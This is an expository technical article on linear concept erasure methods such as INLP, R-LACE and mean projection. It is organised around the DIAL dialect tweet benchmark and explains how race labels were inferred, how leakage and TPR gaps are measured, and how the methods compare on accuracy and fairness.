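# Linear concept erasure on the DIAL dialect tweets: INLP, its successors and what they guarantee

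## The dialect tweets and how erasure is tested on them

Concept erasure refers to machine-learning techniques that change a model's internal vectors so that a classifier can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them. A language model turns each text into a vector of numbers, called its representation, and another component makes predictions from that vector. The vector usually contains more information than the prediction needs. For example, an encoder (the part of a model that produces the representation) trained only to tell happy messages from sad ones can still produce vectors of a few hundred numbers that contain a good deal of information about the writer's age, gender or race. The attribute to remove is called the protected attribute, and the prediction to preserve is called the main task.

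Much of the work on erasing race from text uses one corpus of American tweets from 2013. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) collected the tweets and inferred which were in African-American English (AAE) and which were closer to the language of white users, which later work calls Standard American English (SAE). *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used the corpus to test iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that repeatedly finds and deletes directions in the text's vectors that reveal the attribute being erased.

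Removing race from the inputs of a sentiment classifier is meant to stop it from using dialect to predict mood. If most of the happy tweets in the training data are in AAE and most of the sad ones are in SAE, a classifier that relies on dialect will tend to misjudge happy tweets in SAE and sad tweets in AAE. Withholding the race label does not help, because the classifier can infer race from the words. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had credit ratings and hiring in mind, where the same shortcut would do real harm, but they used tweets because they knew of no public data for those decisions that met their needs.

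Whether an attribute counts as removed depends on the kind of classifier used to test for it. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold, so its boundary between two groups is always flat. A nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network, can have a curved one. If one group occupies two opposite corners of a square and the other group the remaining two, no straight line separates them, but a small neural network easily can. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define a weaker goal, linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than a rule based only on the proportions of the labels. This goal is useful because the last layer of a neural classifier is typically linear.

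### From census blocks to dialect labels

Blodgett and colleagues had no record of any user's race, so they used census data for the places people tweeted from. Of the 16 billion public tweets in their archive, 90 million had coordinates inside a US census block group, an area that typically holds 600 to 3,000 people. To keep casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or with three or more hashtags, and everything by users with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. They looked up the shares of residents who were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian in each tweet's block group, then averaged these shares over all of a user's tweets.

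So far the numbers describe places. The second step brings in the words, through a statistical model with four vocabularies, one for each census category. The model treats every tweet as a mixture of the four, and the fitting procedure goes through the corpus again and again, reassigning each word to a category *k* with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{N_{wk}+\beta/V}{N_k+\beta}\times\frac{N_{mk}+\alpha\,\pi_{uk}}{N_m+\alpha}$$

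The first fraction is the smoothed share of category *k*'s words elsewhere in the corpus that are *w* (*V* is the vocabulary size and β a smoothing constant). The second combines the share of the other words in message *m* already assigned to *k* with π, the census share of category *k* in the places where user *u* tweets. The constant α sets the weight of π. Blodgett and colleagues chose 10, which gives π the weight of ten words. Sampled messages averaged 9.4 words and symbols, so the neighbourhood counts for about as much as the text. The model can still classify a tweet from a largely black neighbourhood as not AAE if its words are more typical of other categories, and it allows one author to write in different dialects at different times.

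The group could not check millions of tweets by hand, so they tested whether the scores matched features of AAE that linguists had already documented. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as probable under the African-American vocabulary as outside it; "sholl", for "sure", was about 1,800 times as probable. Habitual *be*, as in "I be tripping", was almost 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with high African-American scores as in the white-aligned comparison set.

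This is good evidence that the model found a dialect, but much weaker evidence about the race of any particular author. Blodgett and colleagues describe the census averages as a "rough proxy" and note that not all African-Americans speak AAE and not all its speakers are African-American. Some later papers that use the corpus keep this distinction. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) calls the tweets "black-aligned" because their authors may not belong to the group. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) states that the race labels are dialect-based proxies, not self-reports.

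Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, measured the difference. They asked Twitter users their race, and 374 answered African-American. They tested classifiers trained on the Blodgett labels using AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (guessing scores .5). The user-level classifiers averaged .970 over the four categories when tested against other Blodgett labels. Against self-reported African-American identity, the score was .729, or .802 for a variant that rated single messages and averaged the ratings. Some of that drop presumably comes from the change of users rather than from the labels, but a classifier trained on the words of the survey's own participants, a far smaller group, reached .866.

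More recently, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested the Blodgett model on C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. They asked three native speakers whether the texts it had picked out contained identifiable features of African American Language, their term for the variety. The annotators found such features in 44.7% of the texts that the model scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it scored at 0.9 or more. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. These percentages cannot be carried over to the corpus, because web pages differ greatly from tweets. But they do show that a word-counting model can mistake the vocabulary of a subject for a dialect in any kind of text, even when it gives a high score.

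### Two tasks and several names

Elazar and Goldberg turned the corpus into a benchmark. They kept only AAE and SAE annotations with a confidence above 80%, and removed duplicates and tweets of fewer than three tokens (words or symbols). For the sentiment task, they drew up lists of happy and sad emojis, labelled each tweet by the emojis in it, discarded tweets with emojis from both lists, and deleted the emojis so that a classifier had to rely on the words. The second task is to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, after the tokens that reveal the answer have been deleted. They chose tasks with no inherent connection to race because, if race shows up in representations trained for these, it probably shows up in more sensitive applications too.

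The sentiment labels are noisy. A classifier trained to predict them reached only 67.4%, compared with 81.2% for mentions, and Elazar and Goldberg found that many of the misclassified tweets were ambiguous in mood without the emoji. The race labels are unusually easy to predict from language because they were inferred partly from the tweets' words and the 80% threshold discards the doubtful cases. Elazar and Goldberg call this an extreme case. A higher score does not mean a stronger dialect, since Blodgett and colleagues found that the grammatical constructions they tracked were most common in tweets scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 and became rarer above that, perhaps because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter.

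The benchmark has a balanced and a skewed version. The balanced version has 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets. Each sentiment and each dialect makes up half of the tweets, so guessing either label gives 50% accuracy. In the skewed version, the two sentiments are still equally common, but the dialects are unevenly split between them. Elazar and Goldberg illustrate this design with a gender example in which men write 80% of the positive tweets and women write 80% of the negative ones.

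Later papers use several names for this material. DIAL, short for "dialectal tweets", is Elazar and Goldberg's name for the whole corpus. TwitterAAE is the name on the project's website, and *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) uses it for the sentiment task. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) calls the sentiment version Moji. Its training set has 100,000 tweets: 40% happy and AAE, 40% sad and SAE, and 10% each of the other two combinations. The test set is balanced. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) still uses that version and treats the dialect label as the author's ethnicity. Simai and colleagues use the names DIAL-Sentiment and DIAL-Mention, and their sentiment version has different class balances from Moji, so two results reported "on DIAL" may come from different mixtures of tweets.

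### An adversary at chance, an attacker above it

Leakage is how accurately an attacker, a classifier trained on finished representations, predicts the protected attribute from them, compared with guessing. Elazar and Goldberg first trained a network to predict race directly from the tweets, and it reached 83.9% accuracy. They then trained an encoder on sentiment alone, froze it, and trained a small nonlinear network as the attacker on its vectors. The attacker predicted race with 64.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 71.5% on the mention encoder and 73.5% on a sentiment encoder trained on skewed data. The encoders had picked up race without being trained to, even when race did not help predict sentiment.

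The standard remedy at the time was adversarial training. While the encoder is still learning, a second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict race from the vectors, and the encoder receives the adversary's error signal with its sign reversed. Each update pushes the encoder toward vectors that serve the main task but make race harder for the adversary to predict. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0%, no better than chance, but the vectors still contained information about race. Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it scored 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the figure was 59.7%.

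They tried to close the gap with larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's signal, and several adversaries at once. On the balanced sentiment data, only using five adversaries reduced leakage, to 54.8%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% without an adversary to 63.8%. With ten adversaries, the main task could not be trained. On the skewed data, the lowest leakage was 58.6%.

An adversary's failure during training shows only that this one classifier could not predict the protected attribute while the encoder kept changing. A new classifier might still recover it once the encoder is frozen. Anyone testing erasure should therefore freeze the representations first, train a new attacker on them, and score it on examples that neither the encoder nor the attacker has seen. Ravfogel and colleagues, including Elazar and Goldberg, later described adversarial methods as "notoriously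 hard to train", and they designed INLP to work without an adversary.

A year after the original experiments, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* that an attacker's success even on this test is not enough to prove bias. They repeated the mention experiments on PAN16, a different Twitter collection with labels for gender and age. After adversarial training, an attacker recovered gender at 53.7% on held-out tweets from PAN16, at 52.6% and 50.7% on two other sets of tweets, and no better than chance on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. Without adversarial training, age was recoverable at 67.9% within PAN16 but at no more than 51.0% in the other three domains. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had learned quirks of one sample, which would not bias decisions about new texts.

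They did not retest race on the dialect tweets, and their conclusion may not carry over. The 59.7% on unseen tweets is evidence against an accident of the training sample. But the same word-based model labeled those tweets, so their words and labels are linked by construction, as they would be in any other tweets it labels. A test as demanding as Barrett's would need tweets by people who had stated their own race. The drop from .970 that Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar measured gives some reason to expect a weaker signal in such tweets.

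### Leakage, TPR gap and demographic parity

Leakage concerns the representation. Whether the predictions treat the two groups alike is a separate matter, and the erasure literature measures it in two main ways. Demographic parity holds when both groups receive each prediction at the same rate, and papers report the difference between the rates. The TPR gap (for true positive rate) looks only at tweets whose correct label is known to be *y*, and compares how often the classifier gets them right:

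$$\mathrm{GAP}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=\text{AAE},\,Y=y)-P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=\text{SAE},\,Y=y)$$

Here *Y* is the true sentiment, *Ŷ* the predicted one and *Z* the dialect label. The measure is based on equal opportunity, which requires that people who belong to a class have the same chance of being classified correctly, whatever their group. Each of the two sentiments has its own gap, and Simai and colleagues combine the two by taking their root mean square.

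The measures can contradict each other, as two invented cases with 100 tweets per group show.

| Case | Group | Happy tweets predicted happy | Sad tweets predicted happy | Share predicted happy | TPR for happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed sample, no errors | AAE | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100% |
| | SAE | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% | 100% |
| Balanced sample, uneven errors | AAE | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 60% | 70% |
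| | SAE | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 90% |

In the skewed sample, the classifier makes no mistakes, so the TPR gap is zero, but it labels the two groups' tweets happy at rates 60 points apart. In the balanced sample, those rates are identical, but the classifier misses 30% of the happy AAE tweets and 10% of the happy SAE ones.

An attacker that sees only the predicted sentiment can be right 80% of the time in the skewed sample by answering "AAE" for every happy prediction and "SAE" for every sad one, because sentiment and dialect are correlated there. For this reason, Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their attackers on balanced data even when the encoder had learned from skewed data. In the balanced sample, the same attacker does no better than chance, so leakage is zero, but the TPR gap is still 20 points.

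Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that this last combination cannot occur. They reason that on balanced data, a representation without leakage guarantees demographic parity, and therefore equal true positive rates. It does guarantee demographic parity, because if the vector is statistically independent of the group, so is every prediction that depends on the vector alone. But equal true positive rates do not follow. They prove that the rates of happy predictions on happy and sad tweets must add up to the same total for both groups, then treat each rate as equal separately. In the balanced case above, the totals are equal (70 + 50 for AAE, 90 + 30 for SAE) but the separate rates differ. Ravfogel and colleagues, by contrast, write that making a classifier oblivious to an attribute does not in general ensure equality of odds or of opportunity, although it tends to go with them in practice,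 and they measure the TPR gap directly in their experiments on the tweets.

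## Iterative nullspace projection and its results on the tweets

INLP modifies the vectors produced by a trained encoder without changing the encoder itself. It finds a direction along which AAE and SAE tweets differ, sets every vector's component along that direction to zero, and then looks for another. Ravfogel and colleagues use only linear classifiers to find the directions, so the method doesn't protect against nonlinear attackers, but it replaces unstable adversarial training with a fixed calculation.

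### Deleting one direction at a time

Write *x* for a tweet's vector and *w* for the weights of a linear classifier for race, so that the classifier's score for the tweet is *w · x*. If *w* has length 1, this score is the distance that *x* extends along *w*. Subtracting that much of *w* from *x* leaves a vector with a score of zero:

$$Px = x-(w\cdot x)\,w,\qquad P=I-ww^{\top}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Take *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and a tweet at (2, 1). The tweet's score is 2, and the projection moves it to (0.8, −0.6), where its score is 0. The projection also gives every other tweet a score of 0, so the classifier gives them all the same label. The vectors that score 0 make up the nullspace of *w*, which gives the method its name. *Px* is the point in the nullspace closest to *x*, so no other projection onto the nullspace moves *x* less.

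Deleting one direction is rarely enough, because a vector with hundreds of dimensions can encode the same attribute along many directions. In their blog post *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, Ravfogel and Elazar give an example from word vectors, where a linear classifier could at first identify gender perfectly. After INLP removed the first direction it had learned, a new classifier still reached 86%, and accuracy fell to chance only after INLP had removed 35 directions. Removing three hand-picked directions instead ("he" minus "she", "John" minus "Mary" and "father" minus "mother") left accuracy at 98.7%. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier beats guessing the more common label.

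Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. To see why, suppose that training starts with every weight at zero and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For a linear classifier, the adjustment from any one tweet is a multiple of that tweet's vector, so the final weights *w*₂ are a weighted sum of the training vectors. After the first round, all of those vectors lie in the nullspace of *w*₁, and so does any weighted sum of them. Hence *w*₁ · *w*₂ = 0, and the same argument covers every later round. When the projections are multiplied together, all the cross terms vanish:

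$$P=P_n\cdots P_2P_1=I-w_1w_1^{\top}-w_2w_2^{\top}-\dots-w_nw_n^{\top}$$

The order of the rounds therefore makes no difference, and applying *P* twice is the same as applying it once. *P* sends each vector to the intersection of the nullspaces, where all *n* race classifiers give a score of zero. Products of projections do not have these properties in general. The proof also assumes a convex loss and a start from zero, which real training may not satisfy, and rounding errors build up when a program multiplies hundreds of matrices. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore keep the directions from all the rounds and compute the projection onto the intersection directly from them.

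With two dialect labels, each classifier has a single weight vector, so each round costs one dimension. If the original vectors span *r* dimensions, at least *r* − *n* remain after *n* rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues also limit how far a round can distort the distances between tweets. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2-\lVert Px-Px'\rVert^2=(w\cdot x-w\cdot x')^2$$

Two tweets with the same race score stay exactly as far apart as before, and two with very different scores move closer together. The projection protects the geometry of the space, but it may not protect sentiment, since a direction that separates AAE from SAE may also help to separate happy tweets from sad ones. Later work proved that INLP can damage features the main task needs. INLP removes more directions than necessary, so its successors try to delete fewer.

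### Fitting the projection into a sentiment classifier

Ravfogel and colleagues first train the whole network to predict sentiment, then freeze it and run INLP on the vectors that enter the final, linear layer. Because that layer may depend on directions INLP removed, they retrain only that layer on the projected vectors. Retraining cannot restore what INLP removed, because two tweets that differed only along a removed direction now have identical vectors. Ravfogel and Elazar warn users not to put nonlinear layers on top, since these could pick up race from any nonlinear traces that remain.

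An attribute can be linearly guarded over a whole dataset but still be recoverable within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a set of biographies in which gender is guarded overall but recoverable among the nurses. They therefore refine INLP by picking one class at random in each round and training the race classifier only on its members, since the TPR gap compares groups within a class. On the tweets, the classifier might learn to tell happy AAE tweets from happy SAE tweets in one round, and sad AAE tweets from sad SAE tweets in another.

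This should also protect sentiment when the data are skewed. A race classifier trained on all the tweets could then get most of them right by detecting mood, and INLP would delete the direction for mood. A classifier trained only on happy tweets can't use mood to predict dialect, because the tweets all have the same mood.

### The 2020 results

In the dialect tweet experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues encoded the tweets with DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis on more than a billion tweets. They then trained a network with one hidden layer to predict sentiment from the encodings, and applied INLP to that hidden layer. The data had 50,000 tweets of each sentiment and 50,000 of each dialect, and they varied only how sentiment and dialect were paired. At a ratio of 0.7, for example, 70% of the happy tweets were in AAE and 70% of the sad ones were in SAE.

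| Measure | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.6 | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before INLP | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy after INLP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| TPR gap before INLP | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| TPR gap after INLP | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

INLP narrowed the gap at every ratio. At 0.5 and 0.6 the gap shrank modestly, and accuracy fell by 1 and 4 points respectively. At 0.8 the gap shrank by two thirds, but accuracy fell by 17 points. The tradeoff was worst at 0.7, where accuracy fell by 15 points and the gap by 14. Even the balanced data had a gap of 0.19 before erasure, so the pairing of dialect with mood cannot be the only cause of unequal errors.

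The accuracy loss depends heavily on when INLP stops. In an appendix, Ravfogel and colleagues plot accuracy and the gap against the number of rounds at the 0.8 ratio. Over the first 180 rounds, the gap narrowed greatly with little loss of accuracy, and after that both fell faster. They call their stopping point "somehow arbitrary". Their published script, *run_deepmoji_debiasing.sh*, sets *n* to 300 at all four ratios. If the table comes from that setting, stopping earlier would have preserved much of the accuracy at 0.8 but left a larger gap.

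The TPR gap should at least be read alongside accuracy, because a small gap can also mean that the classifier is almost guessing and so does equally badly on both dialects. When *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* reran INLP with the original code at the 0.8 ratio, the gap fell from 0.40 to 0.01, but accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.52. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) considers the gap a poor indicator of fairness when the main-task label and the protected attribute are correlated, because erasure then lowers task performance as well.

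The 2020 table does not report leakage, so it cannot show how well INLP hid race in these tweets from linear or nonlinear classifiers. The same paper reports nonlinear recovery for gender in word vectors, where INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors. The 85.0% result shows that a nonlinear classifier can sometimes recover much of what linear erasure hides from a linear one, but it does not estimate how much information about race remains in DIAL after INLP.

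Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that attributes "are not protected under non-linear classifiers". INLP also needs a large training sample from the same distribution as the test data. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* trained the sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets but gave INLP race labels for only 5,000 of them, and sentiment accuracy fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.57–0.59 across all four ratios.

### A skewed test set would explain part of the accuracy loss

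In the 2020 table, accuracy before INLP rises with the skew, from 0.76 to 0.84, which is odd if the test set was balanced. A classifier that learns to use dialect as a shortcut for mood should do worse on balanced tweets, where the shortcut fails as often as it works. Ravfogel and colleagues do not say how they balanced the test set. Their script passes the ratio to the code that reads the data, which is consistent with a skewed test set but does not prove that it was skewed.

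The rerun in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* allows a numerical check, because it used a balanced test set. The TPR gap is roughly the difference in accuracy between tweets that fit the training pattern (happy AAE and sad SAE) and tweets that go against it. If a share *r* of the test tweets fits the pattern, then

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\text{balanced accuracy}+(r-0.5)\times\text{TPR gap}$$

Applying this formula to the results before INLP gives the accuracy to expect on a test set as skewed as the training set.

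| Ratio | Balanced accuracy in the rerun | TPR gap in the rerun | Expected accuracy on a skewed test set | Accuracy in the 2020 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The last two columns never differ by more than 0.01, so the 2020 test set very likely had the same skew as the training set, though this is still an inference.

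If so, part of the accuracy that INLP lost had come from the shortcut. At 0.8 the gap fell by 0.30, which by the formula accounts for 0.3 × 0.30, or 9 points, of the 17-point loss. The other 8 points would be real damage to sentiment prediction. At 0.7 the shortcut accounts for only about 3 of the 15 points lost. These estimates are rough, because the formula assumes that the reported gap is close to the average for the two sentiments. They suggest that INLP did considerably less damage at 0.8 than the table implies, but only slightly less at 0.7.

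### Lower leakage without fairer predictions

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, report the leakage figures missing from the 2020 table. They also used DeepMoji, followed by two trainable layers of 300 units each, and they trained at the 0.8 ratio and tested on balanced data. They ran their attacker, a linear support vector machine, on the last hidden layer and separately on the network's output, which is the score used to classify a tweet as happy or sad. They report the gap separately for each sentiment, so the table lists both. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

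| Model | Accuracy | TPR gap | Gap for the other sentiment | Leakage from hidden layer | Leakage from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 71.59 | 31.81 | 48.41 | 85.56 | 70.09 |
| INLP | 68.54 | 25.13 | 40.70 | 66.64 | 66.19 |
| Adversarial training, one discriminator | 74.25 | 13.01 | 28.55 | 84.33 | 61.48 |

INLP removed far more linear information about race from the hidden layer than adversarial training did, but its predictions were less accurate and had a larger TPR gap. Adversarial training barely reduced the leakage, yet it cut the TPR gap by more than half and raised accuracy. The best adversarial variant, which forced several discriminators to learn different features, lowered the gap to 8.42 points with leakage still at 84.52%.

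The final layer needs only one weighted sum of the hidden numbers to choose between two sentiments, so its predictions depend on a single direction in a 300-dimensional space. Race can be easy to detect along the other directions without affecting any sentiment prediction. An attacker that predicts race from the hidden layer can use every direction, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how much race influences the one the final layer uses.

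INLP's own results are consistent with this. After erasure, the attacker predicted race almost as accurately from the output alone (66.19%) as from the whole hidden layer (66.64%). INLP seems to have removed mostly race information that the sentiment classifier wasn't using, and left much of what it was using. By contrast, adversarial training left most of the recoverable race information in the hidden layer, but less of it reached the output.

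Output leakage ranks the two methods in the same order as the TPR gap, but it adds little independent evidence because it can be estimated from the gaps for the two sentiments. On a balanced test set, an attacker that sees only whether the network predicted happy or sad can identify the dialect with an accuracy of 50% plus half the difference between the dialects' rates of happy predictions. That difference equals the average of the two gaps, as long as both favour the tweets that fit the training pattern. For the model without erasure, the average is 40.1 points, so the attacker should score 70.1%, and Han and colleagues measured 70.09%. For INLP, the calculation gives 66.5%, and the measured value is 66.19%.

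Hidden-layer leakage still matters if the aim is privacy, so that someone with access to the vectors can't infer the author's dialect. Every method in the comparison failed by that standard, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, since all the leakage figures are well above 50%. These figures also mean that this run of INLP had not reached linear guardedness on the test tweets, and more rounds or better settings might have narrowed the gap further. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) mention in *Balancing out Bias* that INLP gives better results with more tuning.

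*Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports a second experiment at the same ratio, again with a balanced test set, and found a milder split between leakage and the gap. It combined the gaps for both sentiments into one figure. INLP reduced hidden-layer leakage from 85.75% to 68.15%, but the gap only from 40.21 to 36.81 points. Adversarial training left leakage at 81.98% and reduced the gap to 30.59. The paper's own method trains the encoder to place tweets with the same sentiment close together and push apart tweets in the same dialect. It reduced leakage to 55.75% and the gap to 13.92, and raised accuracy from 72.09% to 75.84%. Leakage and the gap can therefore fall together, but a drop in one does not guarantee a similar drop in the other.

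Balancing the training data is simpler than INLP and narrowed the gap almost as much, without trying to hide race. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* started from the same baseline and either discarded tweets from the overrepresented combinations of dialect and sentiment or gave the rare combinations more weight. Both changes cut the gap from 40.21 to about 15 points and raised accuracy to about 76%. Most of the bias on this benchmark therefore comes from the artificial pairing of dialect with sentiment. INLP does not correct that pairing, so when the final layer is retrained on the same skewed tweets, any trace of race that survives the projection still helps predict sentiment.

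## R-LACE and kernelized erasure

In each round, INLP deletes the direction that best predicts the attribute, but that is not always the best one to delete. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) instead chose the projection after which a predictor does worst. Their method, R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure), is linear like INLP but often needs to remove only one direction. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to nonlinear features, hoping to stop nonlinear predictors from recovering the attribute as well. The main experiments in both papers erase gender from word vectors and short biographies, so they don't show how well either method removes race from the DIAL tweets.

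### A game between a predictor and a projection

R-LACE sets up a game with two players. The predictor chooses weights θ and gives each vector *x* the score θ·*Px*. The eraser chooses *P* from the set 𝒫ₖ of orthogonal projections that delete *k* dimensions. The predictor tries to make the total loss small and the eraser tries to make it large:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\,L(\theta,P),\qquad L(\theta,P)=\sum_{i}\ell\big(g^{-1}(\theta\cdot Px_i),\,y_i\big)$$

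Here *L* is the total loss, *yᵢ* is the protected attribute of example *i*, ℓ is the loss for a single prediction, and *g*⁻¹ turns the score into a prediction (in logistic regression, a probability). The user fixes *k* in advance, ideally at the smallest value that still hides the attribute. INLP optimizes only the predictor in this game and removes each θ it finds.

Gradient methods can't search 𝒫ₖ directly, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. In the plane, for example, one projection deletes the horizontal coordinate and another deletes the vertical one, but their average only halves both. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set, the Fantope, which contains all such averages. If the vectors have *D* dimensions, the Fantope consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to *D* − *k*. An eigenvalue of 0 deletes a direction,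 1 keeps it, and anything in between shrinks it.

The predictor and the eraser then alternate gradient steps, the predictor to lower the loss and the eraser to raise it. The eraser's step usually moves *P* out of the Fantope, so the algorithm shifts all the eigenvalues of *P* by the same amount and cuts them off at 0 and 1, choosing the shift that gives the right sum. After the last step, it rounds *P* to a true projection. The rounding seems to change little, since in a test with *k* = 6 every eigenvalue was already close to 0 or 1.

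Alternating updates to *P* and the predictor does not guarantee convergence, and Ravfogel and colleagues saw the loss fluctuate. In the word-vector experiment, they froze *P* after every 1,000 batches, trained the predictor to convergence and recorded its loss. They kept the *P* that gave the highest loss. This guards against a problem Elazar and Goldberg had found in adversarial training, where an adversary's chance-level performance during training was weak evidence of how attackers trained later would perform.

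### Why one direction can be enough

When the predictor is a linear regression with squared error, the game has an exact solution. Let *X* hold one vector per row and *y* the labels, both shifted to have mean zero. The eraser's best move is

$$P=I-\frac{X^{\top}y\,y^{\top}X}{y^{\top}XX^{\top}y}$$

which deletes the single direction *X*ᵀ*y*, the covariance between the vectors and the labels. After that, the projected vectors have no covariance with *y*, so the loss is

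$$\lVert y-XP\theta\rVert^2=\lVert y\rVert^2+\lVert XP\theta\rVert^2$$

and the predictor does best by setting θ to zero and ignoring the vectors. No other projection can push the loss higher, because the predictor can always fall back on θ = 0.

INLP would first delete (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*, the weights of the least-squares regression. The factor (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ gives more weight to coordinates with little spread, since these are more reliable for prediction. The resulting direction predicts the attribute well, but deleting it can leave some of the covariance between *X* and *y*.

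Take two equally common classes in the plane with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 4, and the two are uncorrelated. Along a direction *v*, the distance from the midpoint to either class mean, in standard deviations, is

$$d=\frac{|v_1+v_2|}{\sqrt{v_1^2+4v_2^2}}$$

and the best threshold is right with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *d*.

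| Direction removed | Best remaining direction | *d* | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | 5/√20 ≈ 1.12 | 86.8% |
| (4, 1), INLP's first choice | (1, −4) | 3/√65 ≈ 0.37 | 64.5% |
| (1, 1), the covariance direction | (1, −1) | 0 | 50% |

INLP takes a second round to reduce accuracy from 64.5% to chance. The only direction left is (1, −4), and removing it moves every point to the origin, which also erases any information useful for the main task. Removing (1, 1) instead reduces accuracy to chance in one step and preserves all the variation along (1, −1).

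In this example, (1, 1) is also the direction from one class mean to the other, because with two classes *X*ᵀ*y* always points along the difference between the means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing that direction from the data, a method called mean projection. Finding the direction takes only two averages and a subtraction, with no game or classifier. On word vectors, one mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 50.6%, and INLP took 14 rounds to match it. Linear guardedness holds exactly when the class means are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes in describing LEACE, a later method built on this condition.

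INLP's extra rounds also disturb the rest of the space. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words, INLP had changed 43 of the 120 neighbours and mean projection only 8. INLP also raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, but this gain came mostly from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender, since one mean projection followed by 34 random projections reached 0.478 on average.

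Mean projection is sensitive to outliers. Suppose that after projection, 90% of class A sits at 1 and 10% at −9, while 90% of class B sits at −1 and 10% at 9. Both means are 0, so a regression can't predict the class from these values, yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the points correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a variant that replaces the mean with the Tukey median, a centre point with as many points as possible on every side. The variant guarantees a minimum number of errors after projection, but finding the Tukey median exactly takes too much computation for vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

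On skewed tweets, mean projection can remove part of the mood direction, as INLP can. At the 0.8 ratio, if the effects of dialect and mood on the vectors add, the difference between the AAE and SAE means includes 0.6 times the difference between happy and sad.

### Gender in biographies and word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues tested R-LACE on short web biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. They encoded the texts with BERT, a pretrained language model, keeping its weights frozen, and reduced the vectors to 300 dimensions. After erasure they retrained a linear classifier for profession. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.52% of the time. The TPR gap is the difference in true positive rate between genders, combined across professions as a root mean square.

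| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |

Deleting one R-LACE direction was as effective as deleting 100 INLP directions at preventing linear classifiers from recovering gender, but it lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.2. The number of deleted dimensions can't fully explain INLP's loss, because deleting 100 dimensions with R-LACE lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points.

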